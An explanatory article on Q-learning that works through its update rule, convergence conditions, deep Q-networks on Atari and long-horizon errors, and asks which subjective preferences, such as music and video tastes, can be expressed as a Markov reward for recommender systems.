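# Why Q-learning suits tasks with a well-defined best response and struggles with subjective preferences

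## How Q-learning works and how recommendation is put in its terms

Q-learning is an algorithm for learning by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour using numerical rewards. For each situation, the program keeps an estimate of how much reward each available action leads to in the long run, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Researchers have used Q-learning to play Atari video games at a human level and, since the late 1990s, to recommend web pages, songs and videos. A video game has a built-in score, but a recommender has to derive one from people's reactions, which causes much of its difficulty.

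### A maze and a playlist

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the usual reward for a robot that has to find its way out of a maze: the robot loses one point for every step it spends inside. It therefore gets the highest total by escaping as fast as possible, and anyone with a plan of the maze can compare its route with the shortest one.

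A designer can choose the wrong reward even in a task like this. An exercise in the chapter describes a robot that earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and that shows no improvement however long it trains. Because there is no penalty for delay, a slow escape earns as much as a quick one. The mistake is easy to find and fix because nobody disputes that the robot should escape quickly.

In *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023) describe a system they built at Spotify that uses a modified form of Q-learning to choose a listener's next song. The reward is the predicted probability that the listener will play the track to the end, which they call a proxy for the real preference. They add that the field has no generally accepted way to turn musical preferences into a reward, and that the right song depends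 on the occasion, since music for falling asleep doesn't suit exercise.

Unlike the song, the maze has an outcome that anyone can observe and that settles which choice was better. The service can record that the listener skipped the song, but not why. She may have disliked it, heard it that morning, or arrived at work.

### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Both tasks fit the same mathematical form, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner, called the agent, observes a state, such as the cell the robot stands in, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is always a single number, and moves to a new state. An MDP consists of the states, the actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

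The model also assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state holds everything in the past that matters for what comes next. This assumption is harmless for the robot, since how it got to its cell makes no difference, but it is a large one for a listener.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly their value shrinks. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) multiplies a reward k steps away by γ to the power k. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value when γ is 0.9, and less than 6% when γ is 0.75.

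The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Q-learning estimates the Q-values of an optimal policy. Watkins and Dayan note that several policies, or several actions in one state, may tie for best, but the optimal Q-values are unique. A task has a well-defined best response in the sense that, once the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed, each action in each state has one correct Q-value for the estimates to approach.

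### The update

The agent starts with arbitrary estimates, often all zero, and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". Here s is the state the agent has just left, a is the action it took there, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the state it reached. The letter b runs over all the actions available in s′, and "max" takes the largest of their current estimates. So r + γ max Q(s′,b) is a new estimate of the action's value, made up of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, according to the agent's current estimates. The bracket is the difference between this new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate, α, is the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. At α = 0 the agent would learn nothing, and at α = 1 it would replace the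 old estimate entirely each time. Values in between average out random variation in individual rewards.

The new estimate is calculated partly from other estimates, most of which are wrong early in learning. Watkins and Dayan proved that the errors still shrink to zero under the conditions described in the next section.

A two-cell corridor illustrates the rule. The far cell leads to the near cell, and the near cell leads to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and no other step earns anything. In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the agent walks straight to the goal in each episode.

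On the first pass, the step out of the far cell brings no reward and the estimate for the near cell is still 0, so the far cell's value stays at 0. The step out of the near cell brings the reward of 1, so the near cell's value becomes 0 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. On the second pass, the far cell's update uses that new value, giving 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225. The near cell's value rises to 0.5 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0.5] = 0.75.

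| Pass | Far cell | Near cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the limit | 0.9 | 1 |

The gap between the near cell's value and 1 halves on every pass. The far cell's value lags because the value of the goal travels back only one cell per pass. This is one reason rewards at the end of a long chain of actions take a long time to learn.

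The arithmetic would be the same if the reward of 1 stood for someone saving a song to their library. Q-learning uses the reward as given and has no way to detect an error in it. Even if the goal was worth only 0.3 to the person who set the task, the values would still converge to 0.9 and 1.

### Model-free and off-policy

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that the agent estimates only the Q-values, not the transition probabilities or average rewards. A model-based method would first learn a map of the corridor and then work out a route on it. Learning without a model looks attractive for recommendation because nobody has a model of how a listener will respond.

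Large services still tend to use a model, because trial and error on real customers gives them a worse service during training. Tomasi and colleagues trained their agent on simulated listeners, and Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to train *RecoMind*, a video recommendation system they developed at Pinterest. In both systems, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how a user would react, and the agent learns from those predictions. The update remains model-free, but the Q-values describe the simulated user, and as Tomasi and colleagues acknowledge, the quality of the resulting policy depends on how closely that user resembles real ones.

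Because its update uses the max, Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that the agent can learn about one policy while following another. An agent must sometimes try actions other than the one it currently rates highest, or it would never discover a better one. A common method is to act at random on a small share of steps. Suppose that in the corridor the agent reaches the near cell and randomly turns back. The update for the far cell still uses the estimate for the best action in the near cell, so turning back doesn't distort the far cell's estimate. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including random moves.

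Off-policy learning is attractive for recommenders because companies have large logs of what an earlier policy recommended and how users reacted. In principle, an off-policy method can learn a better policy from these logs.

### Recommendation as an MDP

*Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Afsar, Crump and Far, 2021), a survey of 97 papers, gives the standard formulation of recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem. The recommendation algorithm is the agent, and the users and items are its environment. The action is to recommend an item, and the reward depends on the user's feedback. The survey defines the state as the user's preferences and history with the system.

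No system can fully meet that definition of the state, because systems have a record of the user's history but not of the user's preferences. Engineers therefore use an approximation. WebWatcher, a Q-learning system from 1997 and the earliest that Afsar and colleagues found, treated each web page as a state. Taghipour and Kardan's 2007 web recommender used the last few pages a user had visited, on the assumption that these were enough to predict the next request. Newer systems mostly use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise a user or an item.

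The Spotify and Pinterest designs show what fills each place today:

| | Maze | Playlist | Video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The robot's cell | Features of the user and the session, and the tracks chosen so far | An embedding of the user, and the latest videos with the user's reaction to each |
| Action | A move | One track from a pool of candidates | One video from a catalogue of hundreds of millions |
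| Reward | −1 per step | Predicted probability that the listener finishes the track | Weighted sum of predicted reactions |
| End of an episode | The exit | The end of the session | The user leaves |

In the video feed, each new state adds the latest video and the user's reaction to it, and drops the oldest such pair. A change in the user's mood caused by something outside the app therefore leaves the state unchanged. A longer window of past videos would capture more information, but Ben Ayed and colleagues point out that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the window's length.

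Their reward is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of several reactions, such as saving a video, watching it, hiding it or leaving. Choosing the weights means deciding how many hidden videos cancel out one saved video. In their experiment they avoided this choice by rewarding only the predicted probability of a save, with γ set to 0.75. Afsar and colleagues found no definite rule in the literature for designing a reward, and describe the process as mostly trial and error.

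The action can also be a slate, a set of items shown together from which the user may choose one or none. Choosing many items at once makes the number of possible actions enormous. Tomasi and colleagues calculate that a playlist of 30 tracks from a pool of 1,000 allows about 10⁸⁹ possibilities, so their agent picks one track at a time.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is what users say when a service asks them, as in ratings and surveys. Implicit feedback is what a service infers from their behaviour, such as clicks and watch time. Papers define these terms differently. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) count both purchases and ratings as explicit feedback in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, and Ben Ayed and colleagues use "explicit" for every reaction in their system, even leaving the app. The narrower usage is more helpful here because a rating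 is at least an answer to a question about liking, whereas people buy things and close apps for many reasons.

Finishing a song illustrates the difficulty. In their simulations, Tomasi and colleagues saw two clusters of sessions, one in which listeners let most tracks play out and one in which they skipped most. A finished track probably means less in the first cluster, where finishing is the habit, than in the second, but a reward that counts completions credits both equally.

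### Unknown, mismeasured and missing rewards

To say that a recommender "does not know the reward" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The reward may exist but be unknown, as is normal for a Q-learner. Watkins and Dayan define its task as finding the best policy without knowing the average rewards or transition probabilities at the start. A new customer who reliably loves jazz and hates opera presents this kind of problem, and more trials will solve it.

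The reward may exist, but the system may measure it badly. Suppose a listener gets more out of song A than song B, but A lasts nine minutes and she finishes it only half the time, while she finishes B nine times in ten. If completion is the reward and γ is 0, the Q-values approach 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, so the service plays B. More data would make the completion estimates more exact but wouldn't change the choice. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", and here only a better measurement would help.

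Or there may be no single reward to measure. Two friends share a speaker and want different music. Somebody wants another episode tonight and will wish tomorrow that the app had stopped. An engineer can still supply a number for r, and Q-learning can still find the best policy for that number, but the number has then already decided between the two friends, or between tonight and tomorrow. No quantity of clicks could have made that decision. (The sleep music looks like a case of this and is not one. Once the state includes what the listener is doing, an ordinary reward can describe both of her tastes.)

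Q-learning handles an unknown reward well. Any method that maximises reward would go wrong if the reward were mismeasured or missing, including policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards actions followed by more reward. Such failures therefore don't count against Q-learning in particular. Its own weaknesses are in the other parts of the update, especially taking a maximum over uncertain estimates.

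The following sections first cover the conditions under which the update rule finds the best action, then the parts of the rule. They start with the reward r, including whether a preference can be expressed as a reward at all and how clicks and ratings become one. They then cover the state s and what it leaves out, the max over a large catalogue, and the step to s′, in which a recommendation may change the person who receives it.

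## The conditions for finding the best action, and tasks that meet them

### The theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates in Q-learning converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1, whatever values they start from. The proof needs these conditions:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| There are finitely many states and actions | S and A are finite sets |
| The average reward depends only on the state and the action | mean of r = R(s,a) |
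| The chances of reaching each next state depend only on the state and the action | probability of s′ = P(s′; s,a) |
| Rewards stay within fixed limits | −M ≤ r ≤ M |
| Later rewards count for less | 0 < γ < 1 |
| The learner keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state | a table with one entry Q(s,a) per pair |
| The learner tries every action in every state without end | number of tries of (s,a) → ∞ |
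| For each pair, the learning rates shrink, but not too fast | Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞ |

For people's tastes, the most important condition is that an action's average reward in a given state stays fixed. Individual rewards can still be random. A slot machine that pays 10 coins on one pull in twenty meets the condition because its average is fixed at half a coin. If the owner lowers the odds every evening, the average depends on the hour, and the condition fails unless the state includes the hour.

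Watkins and Dayan concede that trying every action in every state infinitely often is a strong requirement, but they point out that no method could guarantee the best policy with less when outcomes are random. The tries can come in any order and need not form a continuous sequence. A shuffled log of old experience would work, as long as every action kept appearing in every state. But a real log is finite, and a music service's log has no record of most songs in most situations.

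The two sums in the last row require the learning rates to shrink, but not too quickly. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions, because their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 0.64. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too quickly. They add up to only about 0.64, so the arbitrary starting estimate permanently keeps half its weight in the result.

A constant rate fails in the other way. Suppose an action ends the episode and pays 0 or 1 with equal chances, so that its correct value is 0.5. With α fixed at 0.5, the estimate lands at 0.5 or above after every 1 and at 0.5 or below after every 0, and it never settles. (The two-cell corridor used α = 0.5 throughout and still converged, because nothing in it was random.)

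Shrinking learning rates suit a task that stays the same. After 1,000 plays of a song, one more reaction moves the estimate by about a thousandth of the gap between the estimate and that reaction. If the listener's taste then changes, the estimate needs roughly another 1,000 plays to get halfway to its new value. Engineers who expect change keep the learning rate constant and accept estimates that keep fluctuating.

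### Why the errors shrink

The usual explanation of why learning from wrong estimates still works starts from a calculation the learner can't do, because it requires the true averages and probabilities. For every state and action at once, replace the estimate with

R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′; s,a) max Q(s′,b)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Mathematicians call this replacement the Bellman operator, after Richard Bellman.

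If two tables of estimates differ by at most 10 in any entry, applying the Bellman update with γ = 0.9 to both leaves them differing by at most 9. Both calculations add the same average reward, so it cancels out. The largest entries for each next state differ by at most 10, and averaging over next states can't increase that difference. Multiplying by γ then reduces it to at most 9. After 22 updates, the difference is below 1. With γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes 230 updates.

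Exactly one table stays the same under this operation, and it holds the optimal Q-values. There cannot be two, because the operator would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. If one of the two tables in the comparison is this one, the gap between them is the other table's error, so each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

Q-learning does this with samples, one pair at a time, using one observed reward and next state in place of the averages. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) combines the shrinking with a result that goes back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951. The result is that a running estimate built from noisy samples converges to their true mean if the learning rates meet the two conditions.

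Watkins and Dayan's argument uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one step of the learner's experience (state, action, reward, next state and learning rate α). The cards are stacked in order, with the starting estimates on the bottom card. To take an action, a player searches down from the top for a card with the same state and action, and tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting estimate.

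The Q-learner's current estimates are exactly the optimal values of this card game. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real task, and its optimal values approach the real ones. Learning goes wrong when the task changes midway because the deck then mixes cards from two different tasks.

### What "well-defined" requires

The theorem allows ties for the best action, and it doesn't require the best action to turn out well most of the time. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 10 on one try in five and nothing otherwise. With no later rewards, their Q-values are 1 and 2, so the second action is best even though it usually gives nothing.

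Nobody has to know the best action in advance, either. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, someone has to supply the correct output for each one. A Q-learner gets only a numerical reward for the action it took, with no indication of what a better action would have been. The designer of a maze task needs to be able to recognise the exit but doesn't need to know the route to it.

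A task can have clear rules and an undisputed score and still lack a fixed best response. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock, the learner can find paper's Q-value. Against an opponent who adapts, paper wins until the opponent notices, and then its average reward falls. Unless the state includes whatever the opponent is adapting to, the estimate has no single value to approach.

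Conversely, a matter of taste can satisfy the theorem's conditions. A listener whose chance of enjoying each song in each situation never changed, and who always reported her enjoyment honestly, would pose the same kind of problem for Q-learning as a maze. The proof does not require rewards to be objective. Real listeners are harder to learn from because their average enjoyment of a song changes over time, depends on things outside the recorded state, and is measured through unreliable signals.

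### Atari games without a table

Atari 2600 games satisfy the conditions on the reward almost perfectly, because the rules on a cartridge never change and the score is part of the game. The number of states is also finite, but it is far too large for a table, since the console's 128 bytes of working memory can hold about 10³⁰⁸ different patterns.

The deep Q-network (DQN) therefore replaces the table with a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs one Q-value for each joystick action. The network uses the same adjustable numbers for every screen, so what it learns from one screen carries over to similar ones. Replacing the table also breaks the table condition, and Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

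A small example adapted from Sutton and Barto's textbook shows the danger. A learner has one adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of state A as w and of state B as 2w. A always leads to B, B always ends the episode, and no step gives a reward, so both correct values are 0. Suppose w starts at 1, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. The update for A compares its estimate of 1 with a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and raises w to 1.08. This also raises B's estimate to 2.16, so A's next target is 1.944, even further from the correct value of 0.

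Each update for A raises w by 8%, and each update for B, whose target is 0, cuts it by 40%. An agent that plays through whole episodes updates both equally often, so the errors shrink toward zero. If a learner instead works from a log with seven steps out of A for every step out of B, its estimates grow without limit. If the estimates were stored in a table, raising A's would not change B's.

DQN uses two methods to reduce this kind of instability. It stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, so that a run of nearly identical frames doesn't dominate training. It also computes the target with an older copy of the network, which stays fixed between periodic updates. Neither method restores the guarantee. With the seven-to-one log, using the older copy would only slow the growth of w.

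The devices worked well enough in practice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, reported that the first version beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. By 2015 the group had a version that learned 49 games from only the pixels and score, using the same network design and settings for every game, and performed comparably to a professional games tester across the set.

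DQN's designers clipped the rewards so that they could use the same settings for every game. Every gain in score counted as 1 and every loss as −1, so DQN maximised a proxy reward even though the games had an official score. If one target is worth 10 points and another 200, the clipped reward treats them alike, and an agent with time for either two small targets or one large one will prefer the small ones.

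DQN also failed badly on some games, which the average doesn't show. It reached at most three quarters of the tester's score on 20 of the 49 games, and it scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the player has to cross a room of ladders, ropes and a rolling skull to fetch a key before earning any points. Random joystick moves almost never get that far, so nearly every update has a reward of 0 and DQN has almost nothing to learn from. The reward is well-defined, but DQN doesn't meet the condition of trying every action in every state.

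### Value-based learning since DQN

Researchers spent the following years improving individual parts of DQN. Rainbow (2018) combined six improvements, one of which counters the upward bias that comes from taking a maximum over uncertain estimates. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the six were especially important, and removing either greatly reduced performance. One replays some stored steps more often than others, and the other adds up several actual rewards before using an estimate. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on the full set of 57 games to 2020, with a system that used a controller to adjust how it learned in each game.

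Researchers are still working on the hardest games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an agent called Wayfarer. Among agents that learn from a single stream of play, it has the best results so far on ten especially difficult games, with its largest gains on games such as Montezuma's Revenge. Wayfarer uses Q-learning to train two networks. One learns skills, such as crossing a room, from rewards the agent gives itself for reaching hard-to-reach parts of the game. The other learns from the game's score when to use each skill and when to press a single button. A skill lets the agent reach distant states with one decision, which partly meets the condition that DQN failed to meet.

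The agent also doesn't clip rewards, so it preserves the difference between large and small ones. It compresses the values it learns, so that 10 becomes about 2.3 and 200 becomes about 13, and converts them back before comparing actions.

Outside games, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling mobile networks, calls value-based methods "a natural fit" for decisions with a short list of options, such as choosing among configurations. The neural network has to output only a few Q-values, and the agent picks the option with the largest. Such tasks are suitable because they have both a clear measure of success and few options to compare.

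### Clear rewards without Q-learning

Mathematics problems with known answers give a reward as clear as any Atari score. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and returns 1 or 0. Yet most developers of language models don't use Q-learning for these problems, so clear rewards probably don't favour Q-learning in particular.

Seohong Park (2025), in *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, observes that variants of policy gradient methods dominate reinforcement learning for language models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In one common variant, GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program marks them, and training makes the steps in the better-than-average answers more probable and the rest less so. No part of this requires a Q-value. (Developers also train language models on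 rewards learned from human judgement, which a later section takes up.)

Park points out that AlphaGo and its successors, which mastered Go and chess, relied on searching ahead through possible moves and did not learn from one-step updates like those in Q-learning. He says he knows of no real-world success of such updates on the scale of AlphaGo or language models, and asks readers for an example.

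Park's explanation is that data is harder to collect for some tasks than for others. Policy gradient methods generally need fresh attempts by the current policy and can make little use of old ones. This isn't a problem when a computer can easily play another game of Go or write another proof. But a robot would need months to produce as many attempts as developers use to train a language model, and a person would have to stand by to reset it. Off-policy methods can reuse old data many times, and he mentions a robot dog that learned to walk in 20 minutes this way.

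On this account, Q-learning has an advantage where experience is scarce, even when the reward is unclear. Recommendation is closer to the robot than to the board game in how scarce experience is, so engineers have a sound reason to use Q-learning there, whether or not its reward measures what people want.

A clear reward seems to help learning systems in general. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. It cites a test in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This is limited evidence about subjective tasks, because the reviewers seem to have had no trouble judging the papers, whereas subjective tasks involve differences in taste, as when two people like different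 songs. The gap also does not favour Q-learning over its rivals, since developers train language models mostly by policy gradients.

### The long-horizon problem

Park argues that Q-learning does badly even on tasks with a clear reward if they require a long chain of decisions, by which he means more than about 100 meaningful steps. In the corridor example, Q-learning used the near cell's estimate to update the far cell's. If a neural network gets the near cell's estimate slightly wrong, the far cell's estimate includes that error plus its own, and errors keep accumulating back along the chain.

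The shrinking argument limits how much error can accumulate. If every estimate is within ε of its own target, each can differ from the correct Q-value by up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 1,000ε at γ = 0.999. Park suspects that this accumulation is the main reason practitioners almost never set γ above 0.999.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the lock opens. Nothing in the lock is random, and the training data covered every state and action evenly. Even the longest version, with 4,096 states, would need a table of only 8,192 entries.

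The researchers trained two forms of DQN. The ordinary form calculates its training targets from one actual reward and then an estimate. The other adds up 64 actual rewards before using an estimate, which reduces a chain of 4,096 estimates to one of 64. As the lock grew longer, the ordinary form's performance fell faster. Both forms matched their own targets about equally well, but the ordinary form's estimates were much further from the correct Q-values, with larger errors in states further from the end. Bigger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. The researchers accept that a much larger network, trained very slowly, might still succeed.

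They also tested four standard methods on simulated robot tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes, with up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. No method solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the eight cubes. This is weaker evidence against Q-learning than the lock, because the methods that failed include one that simply imitates the recorded behaviour and another that doesn't learn from one-step estimates. On the cubes, methods got almost nowhere unless they divided the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that reaches it. So part of the difficulty is representing a long plan, whatever method finds it.

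Adding up more actual rewards also has drawbacks. The rewards come from what the earlier policy did, so the method assumes that this policy behaved nearly optimally over short stretches. *Transitive RL* (2025) notes that longer sums vary more from one attempt to the next. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training only on segments of fixed length can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. If a choice leads to a reward 20 steps later and every segment is 10 steps long, no segment contains both the choice and the reward.

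*Transitive RL* proposes splitting the path instead. It estimates the distance from a start to a goal by combining the estimates for two shorter paths that meet at a point in between. A path of 1,024 steps then needs about 10 rounds of doubling, compared with 1,024 rounds of one-step updates. The method assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. In *GTRL*, Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) show that when outcomes are random, it learns the value of the luckiest route. In their example, an action is equally likely to lead to a state one step from the goal or to a corridor 10 steps long. The correct value is 0.938, but the splitting method arrives at 0.980 however much data it has. They correct this by adding an ordinary one-step update, which averages over both outcomes, and report the highest average success rate on 19 benchmark tasks.

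Splitting the path requires a goal state, which a maze and a cube-stacking task have but an evening of listening doesn't. Recommenders have so far mostly avoided the long-horizon problem by looking only a short way ahead. Pinterest's experiment used a discount factor of 0.75, which limits accumulated error to four times the error in a single step. A service that tried to maximise users' satisfaction over months would need a discount factor much closer to 1, so it would face the long-horizon problem as well as the difficulty of measuring satisfaction.

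## Which preferences can be written as a reward

Anyone who uses reinforcement learning assumes that what they want can be expressed as a reward. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives step by step. If the hypothesis holds for a listener's taste, some reward matches that taste and engineers only have to find it. Otherwise no such reward exists, and more work on clicks and ratings won't produce one.

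In this form the hypothesis is too vague to prove or refute. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) defines the hypothesis's terms and shows exactly which preferences it covers.

### Five conditions on a preference

They define a goal as a preference between histories. A history is a finite, ordered record of what happened, such as everything a viewer watched in an evening. Because outcomes are uncertain, the preference must also cover lotteries, such as an even chance of one evening or another. The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step. Each step may have its own discount factor.

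"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" proves that a preference can be written as a reward if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four of them are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, the conditions for rational choice under uncertainty that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

Completeness requires that, given any two evenings, the viewer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A real viewer may do neither when one evening is a harrowing war documentary and the other is a comedy. This differs from indifference because someone indifferent between two comedies would choose the one with the sharper picture, but a sharper picture might not settle the choice between the documentary and the comedy.

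Transitivity rules out cycles. A listener who prefers jazz to folk and folk to pop must prefer jazz to pop. She might break this rule by attending to the playing when she compares jazz with folk, the lyrics when she compares folk with pop, and the beat when she compares pop with jazz. No reward can reproduce her cycle, since each style would need a higher number than the next all the way round. (The pooled choices of a group can also form a cycle, as an example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) illustrates.)

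The independence axiom says that a viewer who prefers film A to film B must also prefer a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin. People often break this axiom when one option is certain. Suppose a viewer prefers a good film for certain to an 80% chance of a superb one and otherwise nothing. If her connection works only one night in four, she is choosing between a 25% chance of the good film and a 20% chance of the superb one. The bad connection adds the same chance of nothing to both options, so she should still choose the good film, but many people switch in choices like this.

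Suppose a parent ranks a brilliant cartoon above an ordinary one, and the ordinary one above a violent film. The continuity axiom requires that some lottery between the brilliant cartoon and the violent film be exactly as good to her as the ordinary cartoon. No such lottery exists for a parent who would accept no chance of the violent film, however small. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study preferences without this axiom. Their rewards are lists of numbers that the learner compares in order, moving to the next number only when the earlier ones tie.

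Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a preference satisfying these four axioms has a utility function u, which gives each history a number and ranks lotteries by the average of u. An engineer could already use the change in u at each step as the reward. But that change may depend on the whole history, so the reward may not be Markov.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. In terms of utility, it requires that for any step t and any two continuations A and B,

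u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An experience may therefore shrink the difference between what could follow, but it can't reverse it. If a viewer prefers a comedy to a drama at the start of the evening, then after the news she may prefer the comedy by less, or stop caring, but she may not prefer the drama. Real viewers break this rule easily, for example by wanting a comedy after a tragedy and a drama after a comedy.

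The axiom leads to a Markov reward in one step. Let B be the empty continuation, with a utility of 0, and call u(t) the reward r(t). The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This has the same form as the Q-learning target, but Q-learning normally adds the restriction that γ is fixed. Modeling a viewer who cares a lot about the next episode after a cliffhanger, and hardly at all after a finale, requires two values of γ.

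Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways people's choices violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals can satisfy the axioms even if her behaviour in pursuing them doesn't. They give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. Their reply works for a designer who can state a goal directly, but is less useful for a recommender, which has to infer goals mostly from behaviour and whose data would show this person making two opposite choices.

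### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier approached the question from the learner's side. They imagine Alice, who knows what she wants, and Bob, a learner who responds only to reward. In an environment with finitely many states, Alice can describe her task in three ways:

| What Alice specifies | Example for a video service |
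|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Any policy that shows both music and news |
| A partial ordering of policies | Mixed policies above all-music ones, and no opinion about the rest |
| A partial ordering of sequences of steps | News among the first three videos is better than news only later |

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. It expresses an ordering if the values follow the order Alice gave.

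Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of task, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. Some of these cases matter little in practice. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, no reward can distinguish them, but the designer has no obvious reason to want one that does. In the more serious cases, the right action in one state depends on what the policy does in another. Their example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

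### A proof with two screens

A smaller example allows a complete proof. An app session always has two screens, one after the other, and each shows music or news. The user wants one of each, in either order. If the state is just the screen number, there are four policies. The user accepts (music, news) and (news, music), and rejects (music, music) and (news, news).

A Markov reward gives each choice on each screen an average reward, r₁ on the first screen and r₂ on the second. The value of showing x and then y is therefore

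V(x, y) = r₁(x) + γr₂(y)

Adding the values of the two mixed policies gives

V(music, news) + V(news, music) = r₁(music) + γr₂(news) + r₁(news) + γr₂(music)

The same four terms also make up the values of the two uniform policies, so

V(music, news) + V(news, music) = V(music, music) + V(news, news)

Suppose both mixed policies are optimal, with value V\*. The left side is then 2V\*, so the values of the two uniform policies also add up to 2V\*. Neither can exceed V\*, because V\* is the highest value of any policy, so both must equal V\*. All four policies are then optimal, so no Markov reward makes only the two mixed policies optimal.

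Dropping the requirement that the mixed policies tie doesn't help, because if each mixed policy had a higher value than each uniform one, the left side would still be larger than the right. Changing γ doesn't help either, since it multiplies the same two terms on both sides. The user's preference breaks the fifth axiom, because she prefers news to music after music and music to news after news.

A service could avoid the problem by choosing one order. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. A reward of 1 for music on the first screen and 1 for news on the second makes (music, news) optimal, with a value of 1 + γ. But (music, music) then gets 1, (news, news) gets γ, and (news, music) gets 0. The user likes (news, music) just as much as (music, news), but it ranks below both of the policies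 she rejects. If the service has no music for the first screen one day, the learner will show her news twice.

The service could instead ask the user for a score at the end, 1 for a mixed session and 0 otherwise. This score isn't a Markov reward, because it depends on both choices. Q-learning can't use it to learn what to show first, because both choices on the first screen earn nothing and lead to the same state, so both Q-values approach γ times the best estimate on the second screen. A policy gradient method that credits both choices with the final score could still settle on one of the mixed policies. The lack of a Markov reward affects every method that needs one, but Q-learning fails to learn from the final score because of its one-step update.

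### Adding the past to the state

The standard reply to such examples is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. Here, the second screen becomes two states, "after music" and "after news". The learner gets a reward of 1 for showing news after music or music after news, and 0 for everything else. Both mixed sessions now have a value of γ and both uniform ones 0, which matches the user's preference. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) developed a general procedure for constructing such states in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*.

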